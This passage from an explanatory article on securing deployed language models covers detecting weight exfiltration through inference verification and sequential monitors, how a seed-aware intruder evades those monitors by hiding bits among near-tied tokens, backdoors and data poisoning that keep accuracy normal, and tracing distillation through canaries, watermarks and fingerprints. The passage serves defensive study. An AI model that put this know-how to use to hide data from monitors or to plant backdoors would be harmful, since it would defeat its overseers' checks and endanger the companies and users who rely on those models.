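*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this. A language model writes one token at a time. It scores each possible next token, and the server picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The server makes this choice using pseudorandom numbers, which are determined by a starting number called a seed. If the company records the seed, it can repeat the calculation on a separate, trusted machine and see which token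 the server should have sent.

The trusted machine can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. Suppose the service sends 500 million answers a day, and 1% of them contain hidden data. A sample of 100,000, or 0.02% of the total, would include about 1,000 answers with hidden data. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the machine can examine all the tokens at once.

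The two machines can produce different tokens even when both are honest, because tiny rounding differences can change the result when two tokens have almost equal scores. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this could affect about 2% of tokens. Their detector therefore calculates the probability that an honest server with the same seed would produce each token, and flags tokens whose probability is below a threshold.

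An intruder who wants to avoid a flag can choose only among the tokens that remain acceptable. If there are *A*<sub>t</sub> acceptable tokens at position *t*, then:

hidden bits in an answer ≤ Σ log<sub>2</sub> *A*<sub>t</sub>

A position in the output can carry one bit of hidden data if two tokens are acceptable there, and nothing if only one is. A free choice among 130,000 tokens could carry about 17 bits. If 2% of positions allow a choice between two tokens and the rest allow no choice, the intruder can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, about 0.1% of what a free choice would allow.

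The results for real models were less clear-cut than in this example, but the limit was still low. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues found that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information without being flagged. A service that sends a terabyte a day could leak at most 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least 200 days instead of one.

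The paper gives two different false positive rates for this result. The abstract gives a rate below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10<sup>−2</sup>%, or 0.01%. This matters because the detector classifies individual tokens. If errors were independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain at least one false flag about 5% of the time at the lower rate and more than 99% of the time at the higher one. Even at the lower rate, 250 such answers would contain about 12.5 false flags on average.

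Rinberg and colleagues deliberately let each company decide how to combine the flags. They assume that the trusted machine and the records are secure, that the intruder can't predict which answers the company will check, and that there is no other route out, so the method doesn't help against someone who walks out with a disk.

### Adding up evidence without adding up false alarms

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a monitor that combines evidence from many answers. Each time the server sends an unexpected token, the monitor checks how close the top two tokens' scores were. A mismatch is probably innocent if they were almost tied, and more suspicious if one was well ahead.

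The monitor first learns how often honest answers contain a mismatch with at least a certain gap. It then starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates the score after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is the mismatch rate for honest answers, and *λ* sets how strongly each answer changes the score. For example, with *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If hidden data raised the share of answers with a mismatch to 40%, the score would typically pass 200 after about 20 answers.

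The monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches 200. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, limits the chance of such a score ever getting that high on honest traffic to at most 1 in 200. The full monitor averages seven such scores, one for each size of gap. Allowing for possible errors in estimating the honest rates, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs, whereas false alarms usually accumulate when a test is repeated. The guarantee holds only while the prompts and software stay similar to those the monitor learned from.

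Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, with 1,000 simulated series of 250 answers for each setting. The next table shows the share of attacks the monitor caught. An intruder who knows the seed can hide data where a mismatch would be most likely to occur without an attack.

| Does the intruder know the seed? | Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
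| No | All four | 0.10–0.18 | 100% |
| Yes | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Yes | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Yes | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Yes | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Yes | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor raised no false alarms in these tests. When the intruder didn't know the seed, the monitor typically needed 6 to 14 answers to catch the attack. A well-informed intruder was harder to detect on the last two models because wide-gap mismatches were more common in their honest answers. This raised the rates that the monitor treated as normal, so the intruder's extra mismatches, all between near-ties, added little evidence.

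For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also built an alarm from the 2025 detector that went off at the first token in the detector's most suspicious class. It went off in at least 98% of the honest series, and it missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, because those intruders used only high-scoring tokens, which the detector put in a less suspicious class. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed this rule, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it shows how much the results depend on the way a company combines the flags.

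The attacks that escaped detection leaked data slowly. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, or almost three years for a service that sends a terabyte of text a day at about four bytes per token. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can't prevent the theft of such small secrets.

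### Gathering that the defender can't log

Some reconnaissance doesn't touch the defender's systems. MITRE ATLAS lists searches of published research as one example, and job advertisements can be just as useful because they often name the software a company uses. If someone reads an old advertisement in a web archive, the company receives no request to log.

Attackers can also work in private by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights are published for anyone to use. The publisher may record the download, but it looks like any other. The attacker can then send the copy millions of queries and see the exact probabilities that a commercial API might hide. As with a hosted model, a company whose product depends on the same model has no record of these queries, and the first activity it can record is the attack itself.

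An eavesdropper can also learn about the topic of an encrypted conversation without sending any traffic. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described one such attack, called Whisper Leak. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the connection can still see the size and timing of each piece. These patterns tend to differ by subject, so an eavesdropper can train a classifier to recognise conversations on a chosen topic. An internet provider or someone on the same wireless network could do this.

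The pieces of the answer still arrive intact and on time, so neither the user's computer nor the provider's server records anything unusual. The provider can only make the pattern less informative, for example by adding random padding, which uses more data, or by sending several tokens together, which makes the answer appear less smoothly.

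## Is a drop in performance an early sign of compromise?

Most of the attackers described so far disturb the service very little, and an eavesdropper who times the pieces of an encrypted answer doesn't disturb it at all. It would be convenient if intrusions affected performance, because operators already monitor it.

"Performance" can mean the accuracy or quality of a model's answers, its speed, or the load it puts on its owner's computers and budget. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and 87 papers, distinguishes between functionality monitoring, which covers whether a system still works as intended, operational monitoring, which covers whether the service is consistent, and security monitoring, which covers attacks and misuse. An operator who looks for intruders in accuracy or speed figures is hoping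 that the first two kinds of monitoring will also detect attacks.

### Accuracy and attacks that only read

A model computes each answer from its weights and the question. Querying the model to train another model on its answers, known as distillation, doesn't change those weights, and neither does copying the weights file. Customers therefore get the same quality of answer as before, and the model's score on a fixed set of test questions doesn't change.

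Bayes' rule gives the value of a drop in accuracy as evidence:

odds of compromise after the drop = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of a drop if compromised / chance of a drop if not compromised

If the attacker only reads from the system, a drop in performance is as likely with the attack as without it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so an operator who thought the chance of compromise was 1 in 1,000 should still think so after the drop.

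An operator who measures accuracy on live questions could see a small drop during a distillation attack, even though the model is the same. If the model gets 90% of ordinary questions right but only 70% of the distiller's harder ones, and the distiller sends 10% of the questions, average accuracy falls to 88%. The MMD detector of Liu and colleagues is better suited to detecting this shift because it compares the questions directly. If the operator trains new versions on customers' conversations, some of the attacker's queries could also end up in the training data, and the attack would then have changed the model, even if nobody intended it.

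### How much load an attack adds

Every query uses some computing power, so load is a more promising signal than accuracy. The table uses the traffic of attacks described earlier and two hypothetical services, one that answers 100 million requests a day and a hospital's document system that answers 200 a day.

| Attack | Requests in a day | Increase for the large service | Increase for the small service |
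|---|---|---|---|
| Membership test on one document | 30 | 0.00003% | 15% |
| Membership test on 1,000 documents, five questions each | 5,000 | 0.005% | 2,500% |
| Moonshot's relay, average | 30,000 | 0.03% | – |
| Alibaba's campaign, near its peak | 3 million | 3% | – |

Only Alibaba's campaign could noticeably increase the large service's traffic, and even that extra 3% could be mistaken for a good week of sales. The small service would almost certainly notice 5,000 extra questions in a day, but 30 would be harder to notice. If its traffic varied only by chance, about seven days a year would have at least 30 more questions than average. Real traffic varies more than that, and the attacker could also spread the 30 questions over a month, asking one a day.

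Extra load can slow a service down, but usually only if it is already close to its limit. For a single machine with requests arriving at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives:

average response time = average processing time / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. If *u* is 50%, 3% more requests make responses about 3% slower. If *u* is 95%, the same increase makes them take more than twice as long. But a 3% increase in honest requests would slow the machine just as much, so the operator can learn nothing more from slow responses than from counting requests. A large provider also spreads its traffic over many machines, which smooths out the delays.

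Load is more useful for noticing stolen computing power.

### When an attack does lower accuracy

Watching accuracy is more useful if the attacker later changes the model. Reconnaissance may come before poisoning, and careless poisoning does damage that an operator can measure. According to NIST's taxonomy, availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics. In one early example, Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters with emails full of words from legitimate messages. The filters learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail, which users would soon notice.

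Some defences check for this damage before the model is deployed. The Region of Non-Interest (RONI) method tests each new training example and excludes it if adding it makes the model less accurate. This is better than waiting until customers are harmed, and NIST also prefers prevention during training to detection during testing or deployment.

Even when poisoning lowers a model's accuracy, the drop comes too late to be an early warning. By then the attacker has gathered information, prepared the poisoned examples and got them into the training data, and the owner has trained the model on them. The drop is evidence of the poisoning, but the reconnaissance may have ended months earlier. Good reconnaissance may also make the drop smaller by helping the attacker choose a more precise attack.

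### Backdoors that pass accuracy tests

Attackers have good reason to preserve normal accuracy, since an owner who sees a bad score may reject the model. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that this was possible with image classifiers. They added marked images with false labels to the training data, so that the model learned to misclassify any image with the mark. On handwritten digits, the backdoored models' error rate for ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean model's, and sometimes lower.

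They then trained a classifier for American road signs to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small picture was stuck on them. The table compares a clean model with three backdoored ones.

| Model | Accuracy on all ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
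| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The flower model scored slightly better than the clean model on ordinary signs, so its average score would give no reason to reject it. But all three backdoored models did worse than the clean one on speed-limit signs, by up to 12 points. An owner who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious. However, someone who has paid another company to train the model usually has no clean version to compare it with, and would see only that speed-limit signs were harder than the others.

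An attacker who wants a stronger effect may have to accept lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, which makes the attack easier to notice. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored model on Swedish road signs, as a user might, and found that the backdoor survived but had a weaker effect. When they amplified the part of the network that recognised the mark, accuracy on marked signs fell from 61.6% to 30.8%, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%.

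A test score is insensitive to a precise backdoor because test questions hardly ever contain the trigger. If the model behaves normally on everything else, then:

drop in accuracy ≤ share of test inputs that contain the trigger

If one input in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including the trigger.

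### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned text a language model needs to learn a backdoor (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every size of model.

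For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. It had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but poisoning it took no more documents. Attackers therefore don't have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks changed by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points, averaging almost zero. The 1.0-point drop was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. When the researchers reran that test on the original, clean model, the score differed from the published one by 1.5 points, which is more than the drop measured with the backdoor.

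The poisoning did show up in one measurement. Just after being poisoned, the model sometimes switched language even when it saw a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text soon corrected most of these mistakes. To notice them, a tester would also have had to guess a phrase close to the trigger, which was three invented Latin-sounding words.

These results show that a model with a working backdoor can still have normal benchmark scores. They don't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial model. Further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not show that their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

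### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even a larger or more varied test would not reveal some backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on records the company has never seen and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has built in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

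The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The model reverses its decision if certain details of an application form a valid signature. To find such an application without the secret key, a tester would have to forge a signature, and cryptographers assume that no efficient method can do this. The bank could therefore query the model as many times as is practical and never find a case where the backdoor changes the decision.

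This construction works for any model, but it guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable only to testers who can't look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model that rely on random features. The company follows the normal training procedure on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly, even with access to the weights and training data. This proof also depends on cryptographic assumptions, and it doesn't cover the methods companies use to train large language models.

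The theorem implies that any efficient test, including an accuracy test, is almost exactly as likely to raise an alarm for an honest model as for a backdoored one. If a test wrongly flags 5% of honest models, it also flags about 5% of backdoored ones. Its alarms then have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so by Bayes' rule they barely change the probability that a model is backdoored.

The company in this example controls the whole training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples has less power. If labelled examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, the same number can teach a defender's model to recognise it. A defender with full access to the backdoored model can rerun the attacker's training and recover the rule for recognising the trigger. If that rule is too hard to learn from examples,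 the attacker can't plant it by poisoning.

That result is more useful for removing a backdoor than for detecting one. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor, and someone who has such inputs already knows that something is wrong. Kaneko also states that the proof doesn't cover detecting a backdoor.

### Drops caused by changing data

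Most models get worse even without an attack, because the world changes and their inputs gradually or suddenly stop resembling their training data. This is called data drift. VentureBeat's *Five signs data drift is already undermining your security models* gives the example of a malware detector trained on old attacks, which may miss newer ones. The detector's accuracy can fall without any change to its weights.

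In May 2025, American agencies and their foreign partners published guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use, which CISA announced in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). According to CPO Magazine, the guidance suggests using speed to distinguish drift from poisoning, since drift reduces accuracy slowly while poisoning causes sharp spikes in problems.

How quickly performance drops is a weak clue to compromise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, defines drift as a gradual or sudden shift. For example, a fraud detector could lose accuracy overnight when a new payment method appears. An attacker can also add poisoned examples slowly. A sharp drop is a good reason to look at recent changes, but the system's owner will have made most of them.

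Correcting for drift can help an attacker, as with the query detectors that learned from contaminated traffic. NIST gives the example of industrial detectors that are regularly retrained on recent sensor readings because the equipment's normal behaviour changes over time. An attacker can imitate the readings of faulty sensors during this training so that the detector later ignores a real attack. The detector would then raise fewer alarms, which the operator might mistake for an improvement.

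Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as a separate unsolved challenge. An operator who can't reliably recognise drift can't work out how much of a drop in performance it explains, or whether an attack explains the rest.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Ordinary software faults can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how hard it was to find three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025. The company said these bugs alone caused the decline in Claude's answers.

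| Fault | Began | What went wrong | First fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 4 September |
| Wrong settings | 25 August | Stray characters, such as Thai in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler error | 25–26 August | The system sometimes discarded the most likely next token | 4 September |

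The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

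Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault. It fixed that fault 30 days after it began, and marked the problem as resolved on 17 September in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The tests were also noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. The reports also seemed to contradict each other, because the faults overlapped and affected platforms differently.

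A rough calculation shows why the early stage was so hard to see. Suppose Claude normally gets 90% of test questions right, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls by 0.24 percentage points. For that fall to be three times the typical random error, a test would need about 140,000 questions. With 16% affected, the average falls by 4.8 points, and about 350 questions would be enough. The test questions also have to go through the same routing as customers' requests, or the fault won't affect them.

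An attacker who spoiled 0.8% of answers would be just as hard to detect with this method, and a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase would affect a far smaller share.

Customers have one more innocent explanation to consider, since a provider may give worse answers on purpose to accounts that it suspects of distillation.

### What a drop is worth as evidence

Suppose that in any month, a company's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised. Suppose also that its score drops noticeably in 5% of normal months and in 10% of months with a compromise, so that a drop is twice as likely under compromise. Over 100,000 such months, the company could expect these results:

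| | Score drops | Score stays steady |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 10 | 90 |
| Not compromised | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Of the 5,005 months with a drop, 10 involve a compromise, and the drops in the rest have innocent causes. A drop therefore raises the chance of compromise from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. To raise it to 50%, a drop would have to be 999 times as likely with a compromise as without one, instead of twice as likely.

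Even a likelihood ratio of 2 may be too high. If nine out of ten compromises only take information, the chance of a drop in those cases stays at 5%, the same as without a compromise. If the tenth changes the model and lowers its score half the time, the average chance of a drop across all compromises is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, which gives a ratio of 1.9.

Several drops in a row are weaker evidence of compromise when they share a cause. Ten independent drops, each doubling the odds, would multiply them by about 1,000 and make compromise slightly more likely than not. But if customers' questions have changed, the score will stay low every month for that reason, and the tenth low score will add almost no evidence to the first.

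A steady score is also very weak evidence that a system is secure, because most attackers would leave the score unchanged. In the table, 90 of the 100 compromises happen in months when the score doesn't drop. A steady score lowers the chance of compromise only from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.95 in 1,000. It doesn't lower the chance of an attack that only reads, and it barely lowers the chance of a backdoor designed to keep accuracy normal.

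### How to use performance monitoring

Performance monitoring is still worthwhile because drift, bugs and crude poisoning harm customers whether or not an intruder is involved. After its three bugs, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters in answers. A narrow test like this can catch a rare fault that would barely change an average score.

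A drop can also add weight to stronger evidence. Suppose a company finds an unexplained login that is 100 times as likely under compromise as otherwise. If the prior chance of compromise is 1 in 1,000, the login alone raises it to about 9%. A simultaneous drop with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it further, to about 17%, if the two signs are independent.

When the score falls, an operator can narrow down the cause with a few comparisons. These require a saved hash of the weights, a fixed set of test questions and a trusted machine running a clean copy of the software.

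| What the operator finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The weights don't match the saved hash | Someone changed the model, with or without permission |
| The weights match, but the live service does worse on the fixed test than the trusted machine | A fault in the live software or hardware, or tampering with it |
| The weights match and both machines score as before, but customers get worse answers | Customers' questions have changed |

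Checking the hash of the model's weights takes minutes and could reveal a change even if the score hasn't fallen, so there is little reason to wait for a drop. But a matching hash shows only that the weights haven't changed since the owner saved the hash. If an attacker had already backdoored the model by poisoning its training data, the hash would still match.

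## If nothing was noticed at the time, can the theft be shown later?

A provider that misses a distillation campaign may get another chance to detect it when the distiller releases a model. The query logs may be gone by then, but training on someone else's text changes a model's weights, and the owner of the text can look for signs of this in the model's answers.

Before accusing anyone, the owner needs to know the p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if the developer never used the text. An owner who tests 1,000 innocent models and accuses the developer of every model with a p-value of 0.001 or less will make about one false accusation.

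### Planted canaries

The easiest test to analyse uses a canary, a unique string that the owner plants in a text. Researchers have used canaries to check how much their own models memorise. For example, *Secret Sharer*, as described in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023), planted secrets in training data and tried to extract them.

Suppose a publisher draws one string at random from 1,000,000 equally likely ones, hides it in the code of a web page, and never publishes the others. Later, the publisher measures a suspect model's loss on every string and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the model was not trained on the published string, the chance that this string ranks first is one in a million. That holds even if the model assigns some strings much lower loss than others, because the random draw had no influence on the model. A first-place ranking is therefore strong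 evidence that the developer trained the model on the string.

The publisher could also accept a lower rank, which makes it easier to catch a model that memorised the string only faintly. If the publisher accuses whenever the canary ranks among the top *k* of *N* strings, then:

false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

Accepting any of the top 1,000 places would raise the limit to 0.1%.

The guarantee holds only if the publisher drew the string at random and the string did not influence other text that the developer might collect. A meaningless string in a page's code meets the second condition because hardly anyone will read or quote it. A judge would also want evidence that the publisher didn't make up the other 999,999 strings afterwards and choose unlikely ones. Depositing the full list with a third party before publication would help.

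The test needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which many chat services don't return. A low rank doesn't prove that a developer is innocent, because they may have removed hidden text from web pages or trained a model that didn't memorise the string.

### Why ordinary membership inference isn't proof

Without a canary, the publisher could still test whether the model's loss on a real article is suspiciously low. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this can't provide convincing evidence, because nobody knows the test's false positive rate. To measure it, the publisher would have to train the same model many times without the article and see how often the loss was just as low. Researchers can do this with their own small models, but an outsider doesn't have a commercial model's training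 data and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

A common substitute is to run the test on articles published after the model's training ended. As Hayes and colleagues pointed out, this may only be distinguishing new text from old. The comparison can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to date. Suppose half of all training runs without the original article would, by chance, produce a model with a low loss on it, while the loss on every newer article would always be high. The newer articles would suggest a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for the original article would be 50%.

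Another substitute is to compare the published article with its unpublished drafts. The final version is usually more polished, which could lower its loss even if the model never trained on it. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removes the *Harry Potter* books from its training data but keeps the Wikipedia pages about them, the model will still assign the published text a higher probability than the same text with the name Leo Osborne. The test will therefore falsely indicate that the developer used the books.

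Near copies cause a similar problem. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag records that merely resemble a training record. They describe an auditor who presents such a test in court, where the accused developer discredits it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar records.

A model that reproduces a long passage word for word provides much stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate of such a test as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If each of 50 tokens had only two equally plausible options, there would be about 10<sup>15</sup> continuations, so the chance of an accidental match after 10,000 prompts would be only about 1 in 100 billion. By this standard, the nearly complete *Harry Potter* book that Ahmed and colleagues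 recovered from Claude is overwhelming evidence that its text was in the training data. But for most training text, no one can recover any passage from the model.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can't put random strings in its customers' answers, but it can leave a hidden pattern in the choice of words. In one common kind of watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list", such as a random quarter of the vocabulary, before the model chooses each token. The model then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count them. If a share *γ* of tokens would normally be green, and a text of *T* tokens contains *G* green ones, then:

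*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a model trained on watermarked text slightly favors the same green tokens. Suppose training raises their share from 25% to 25.5%. In 10,000 tokens, that adds 50 to the expected 2,500, or about 1.2 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. In a million tokens, it adds 5,000 to the expected 250,000, or about 11.5 standard deviations. The owner can therefore detect a weak trace by collecting enough text.

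In the main experiment, one model wrote 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, and the researchers trained another model on datasets containing different shares of them. The table shows the smallest share they could detect under different conditions.

| Owner's access to the suspect model | Owner has the answers the distiller collected | Owner doesn't have them |
|---|---|---|
| Can see its token probabilities | 1% (p-value below 10<sup>−30</sup>) | 5% (below 10<sup>−5</sup>) |
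| Can see only its text | 1% (below 10<sup>−10</sup>) | About 10% (below 10<sup>−5</sup>) |

The text-only test took about 10,000 queries. If a distiller uses thousands of accounts to avoid detection, the last column usually applies. The middle column applies if the owner later identifies those accounts and still has the answers the model gave them. Another drawback of deleting logs after 30 days is that those answers may be gone by then.

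Without a correction for repeated text, the test would flag almost every model, including innocent ones. The owner prompts the suspect model with watermarked text, and the model's answers repeat phrases from the prompts. Sander and colleagues corrected for this by counting each combination of tokens only once and ignoring any that were in the prompt. In the text-only test, this raised the average p-value for innocent models from below 10<sup>−30</sup> to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

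The trace gets weaker when the green list depends on more of the preceding tokens, because each combination then appears less often in the training text. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbots. When the watermark depended on two or more preceding tokens, they found no trace in a million tokens from the student, the model trained on the watermarked text. They also found that rewriting the collected text before training weakened the traces of other watermarks, and more targeted methods removed them.

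### Comparing the real key with decoys

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive test that needs only the suspect's text. The test calculates how a small model's weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. It repeats this calculation for text that the provider's model writes under its real key, and under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used for customers. After removing the changes that ordinary models' answers would also require, it ranks the keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's.

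The statistics are the same as for a canary. The real key has no special connection to an innocent model, so it would come first by chance only once in 1,000 tests.

Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 models they trained on another model's solutions to maths problems. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they caught 79% of the models, compared with 29% for Sander and colleagues' text-only test. When the watermark depended on more of the preceding tokens, the two tests caught 45% and 1.3%. Chang and colleagues' test mostly missed models that had failed to learn maths, which give a provider less reason to worry.

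Further training can hide the trace. The next table shows the share of copies the test detected at a 5% false positive rate, using the watermark that was easiest to detect.

| What happened to the copy after distillation | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Mild compression | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 100% |
| Training on maths in several languages | 33% |
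| Training on general reasoning | 3% |

The last result is no better than chance, but the trace was still in the weights. An older test detected 92% of the same models when given their probabilities and the text used for distillation. A real investigator would rarely have that text.

The owner also has to use prompts on the right subject. When Chang and colleagues gave the maths students everyday chat prompts, the test detected only 11% of them. A negative result on one subject is therefore weak evidence about the others.

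Detection also depends on how much of the training text is watermarked. With the hardest watermark to detect, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the text carried it, and caught more than 90% of copies only when the share reached 75%. A distiller who combines answers from several providers might stay below the detectable share without trying to hide. The training sets in these tests contained only 1,900 solutions, so the share needed could differ for a large campaign.

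According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026. That is too late to help trace Alibaba's campaign, which ran from May to July.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a response that distinguishes copies of a model from unrelated models. The owner can create one by training the original to give arbitrary answers to secret questions, then put those questions to a suspect model, which requires only ordinary access to it. If the owner has ten questions and draws each answer at random from 100 words, an unrelated model would match three or more answers at most about once in 9,000 tests. The owner must keep the questions secret, because anyone who knows them could train an innocent-looking model to fail the test, or could frame a rival.

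This kind of fingerprint is better suited to detecting stolen weights than distillation. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a thief who modifies the original weights and one who trains a new model on the original's answers. Modified weights may still produce the planted answers, unless later training has overwritten them, but a distiller who never asks the secret questions won't collect those answers. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) similarly argue in *Dataset Inference* that planted marks don't always carry over to a copy because they lie outside the model's normal data.

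Newer methods therefore put the fingerprint in ordinary answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tested one such fingerprint on school maths problems, with 100 trials for each method and setting. The fingerprint distinguished student models trained on the marked model's answers from other student models better than a green-list watermark did. Its calculated p-value is an upper limit on the false positive rate.

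*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) considers a thief who steals a watermarked model's weights and distils the model into a new one to disguise the theft. The watermark test flagged 79% to 81% of the new models' texts, but only 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from models distilled from an unmarked original. An owner could therefore look for a high rate of flags in a batch of texts from a suspect model.

### Dataset inference

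Maini and colleagues proposed a test that works even if the owner prepared nothing in advance. Any copy of a model is influenced by the original's training data, whether the thief took the weights or only copied its answers. The owner has that data and can check whether the suspect model responds differently to it than to similar data the original never saw.

For an image classifier, the owner adds noise to an image in a random direction, step by step, until the suspect model's label changes, and repeats this in several random directions. Images from the original model's training data tend to need more noise, because training pushes them away from the boundaries between classes. The owner needs only the suspect's labels, and can test 100 images with fewer than 30,000 queries.

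The difference is too small to show whether any one image was in the training data, but averaging over many images can reveal it. Suppose private training images score half a standard deviation higher than public ones on average. Comparing one image of each kind would show almost nothing, but with 50 of each, the difference between the two averages would be 2.5 times its typical random error.

A test by Maini and colleagues could identify most kinds of copied model with more than 99% confidence while revealing at most 50 private images. Training the stolen weights further didn't hide the theft. The test was weaker for copies trained only on the original's answers to other images, and for copies made with artificial images. It did not flag an independent model trained on separate data.

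That independent model was an easy case. Two companies that honestly trained on the same public images could look like thief and victim, so the test is convincing only if the owner's data was private. The owner must also reveal some of that data to make the accusation. A later version of the test, for language models, compares published text with unpublished drafts, and Zhang and colleagues' objections to drafts apply to it.

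### Identifying the teacher from ordinary text

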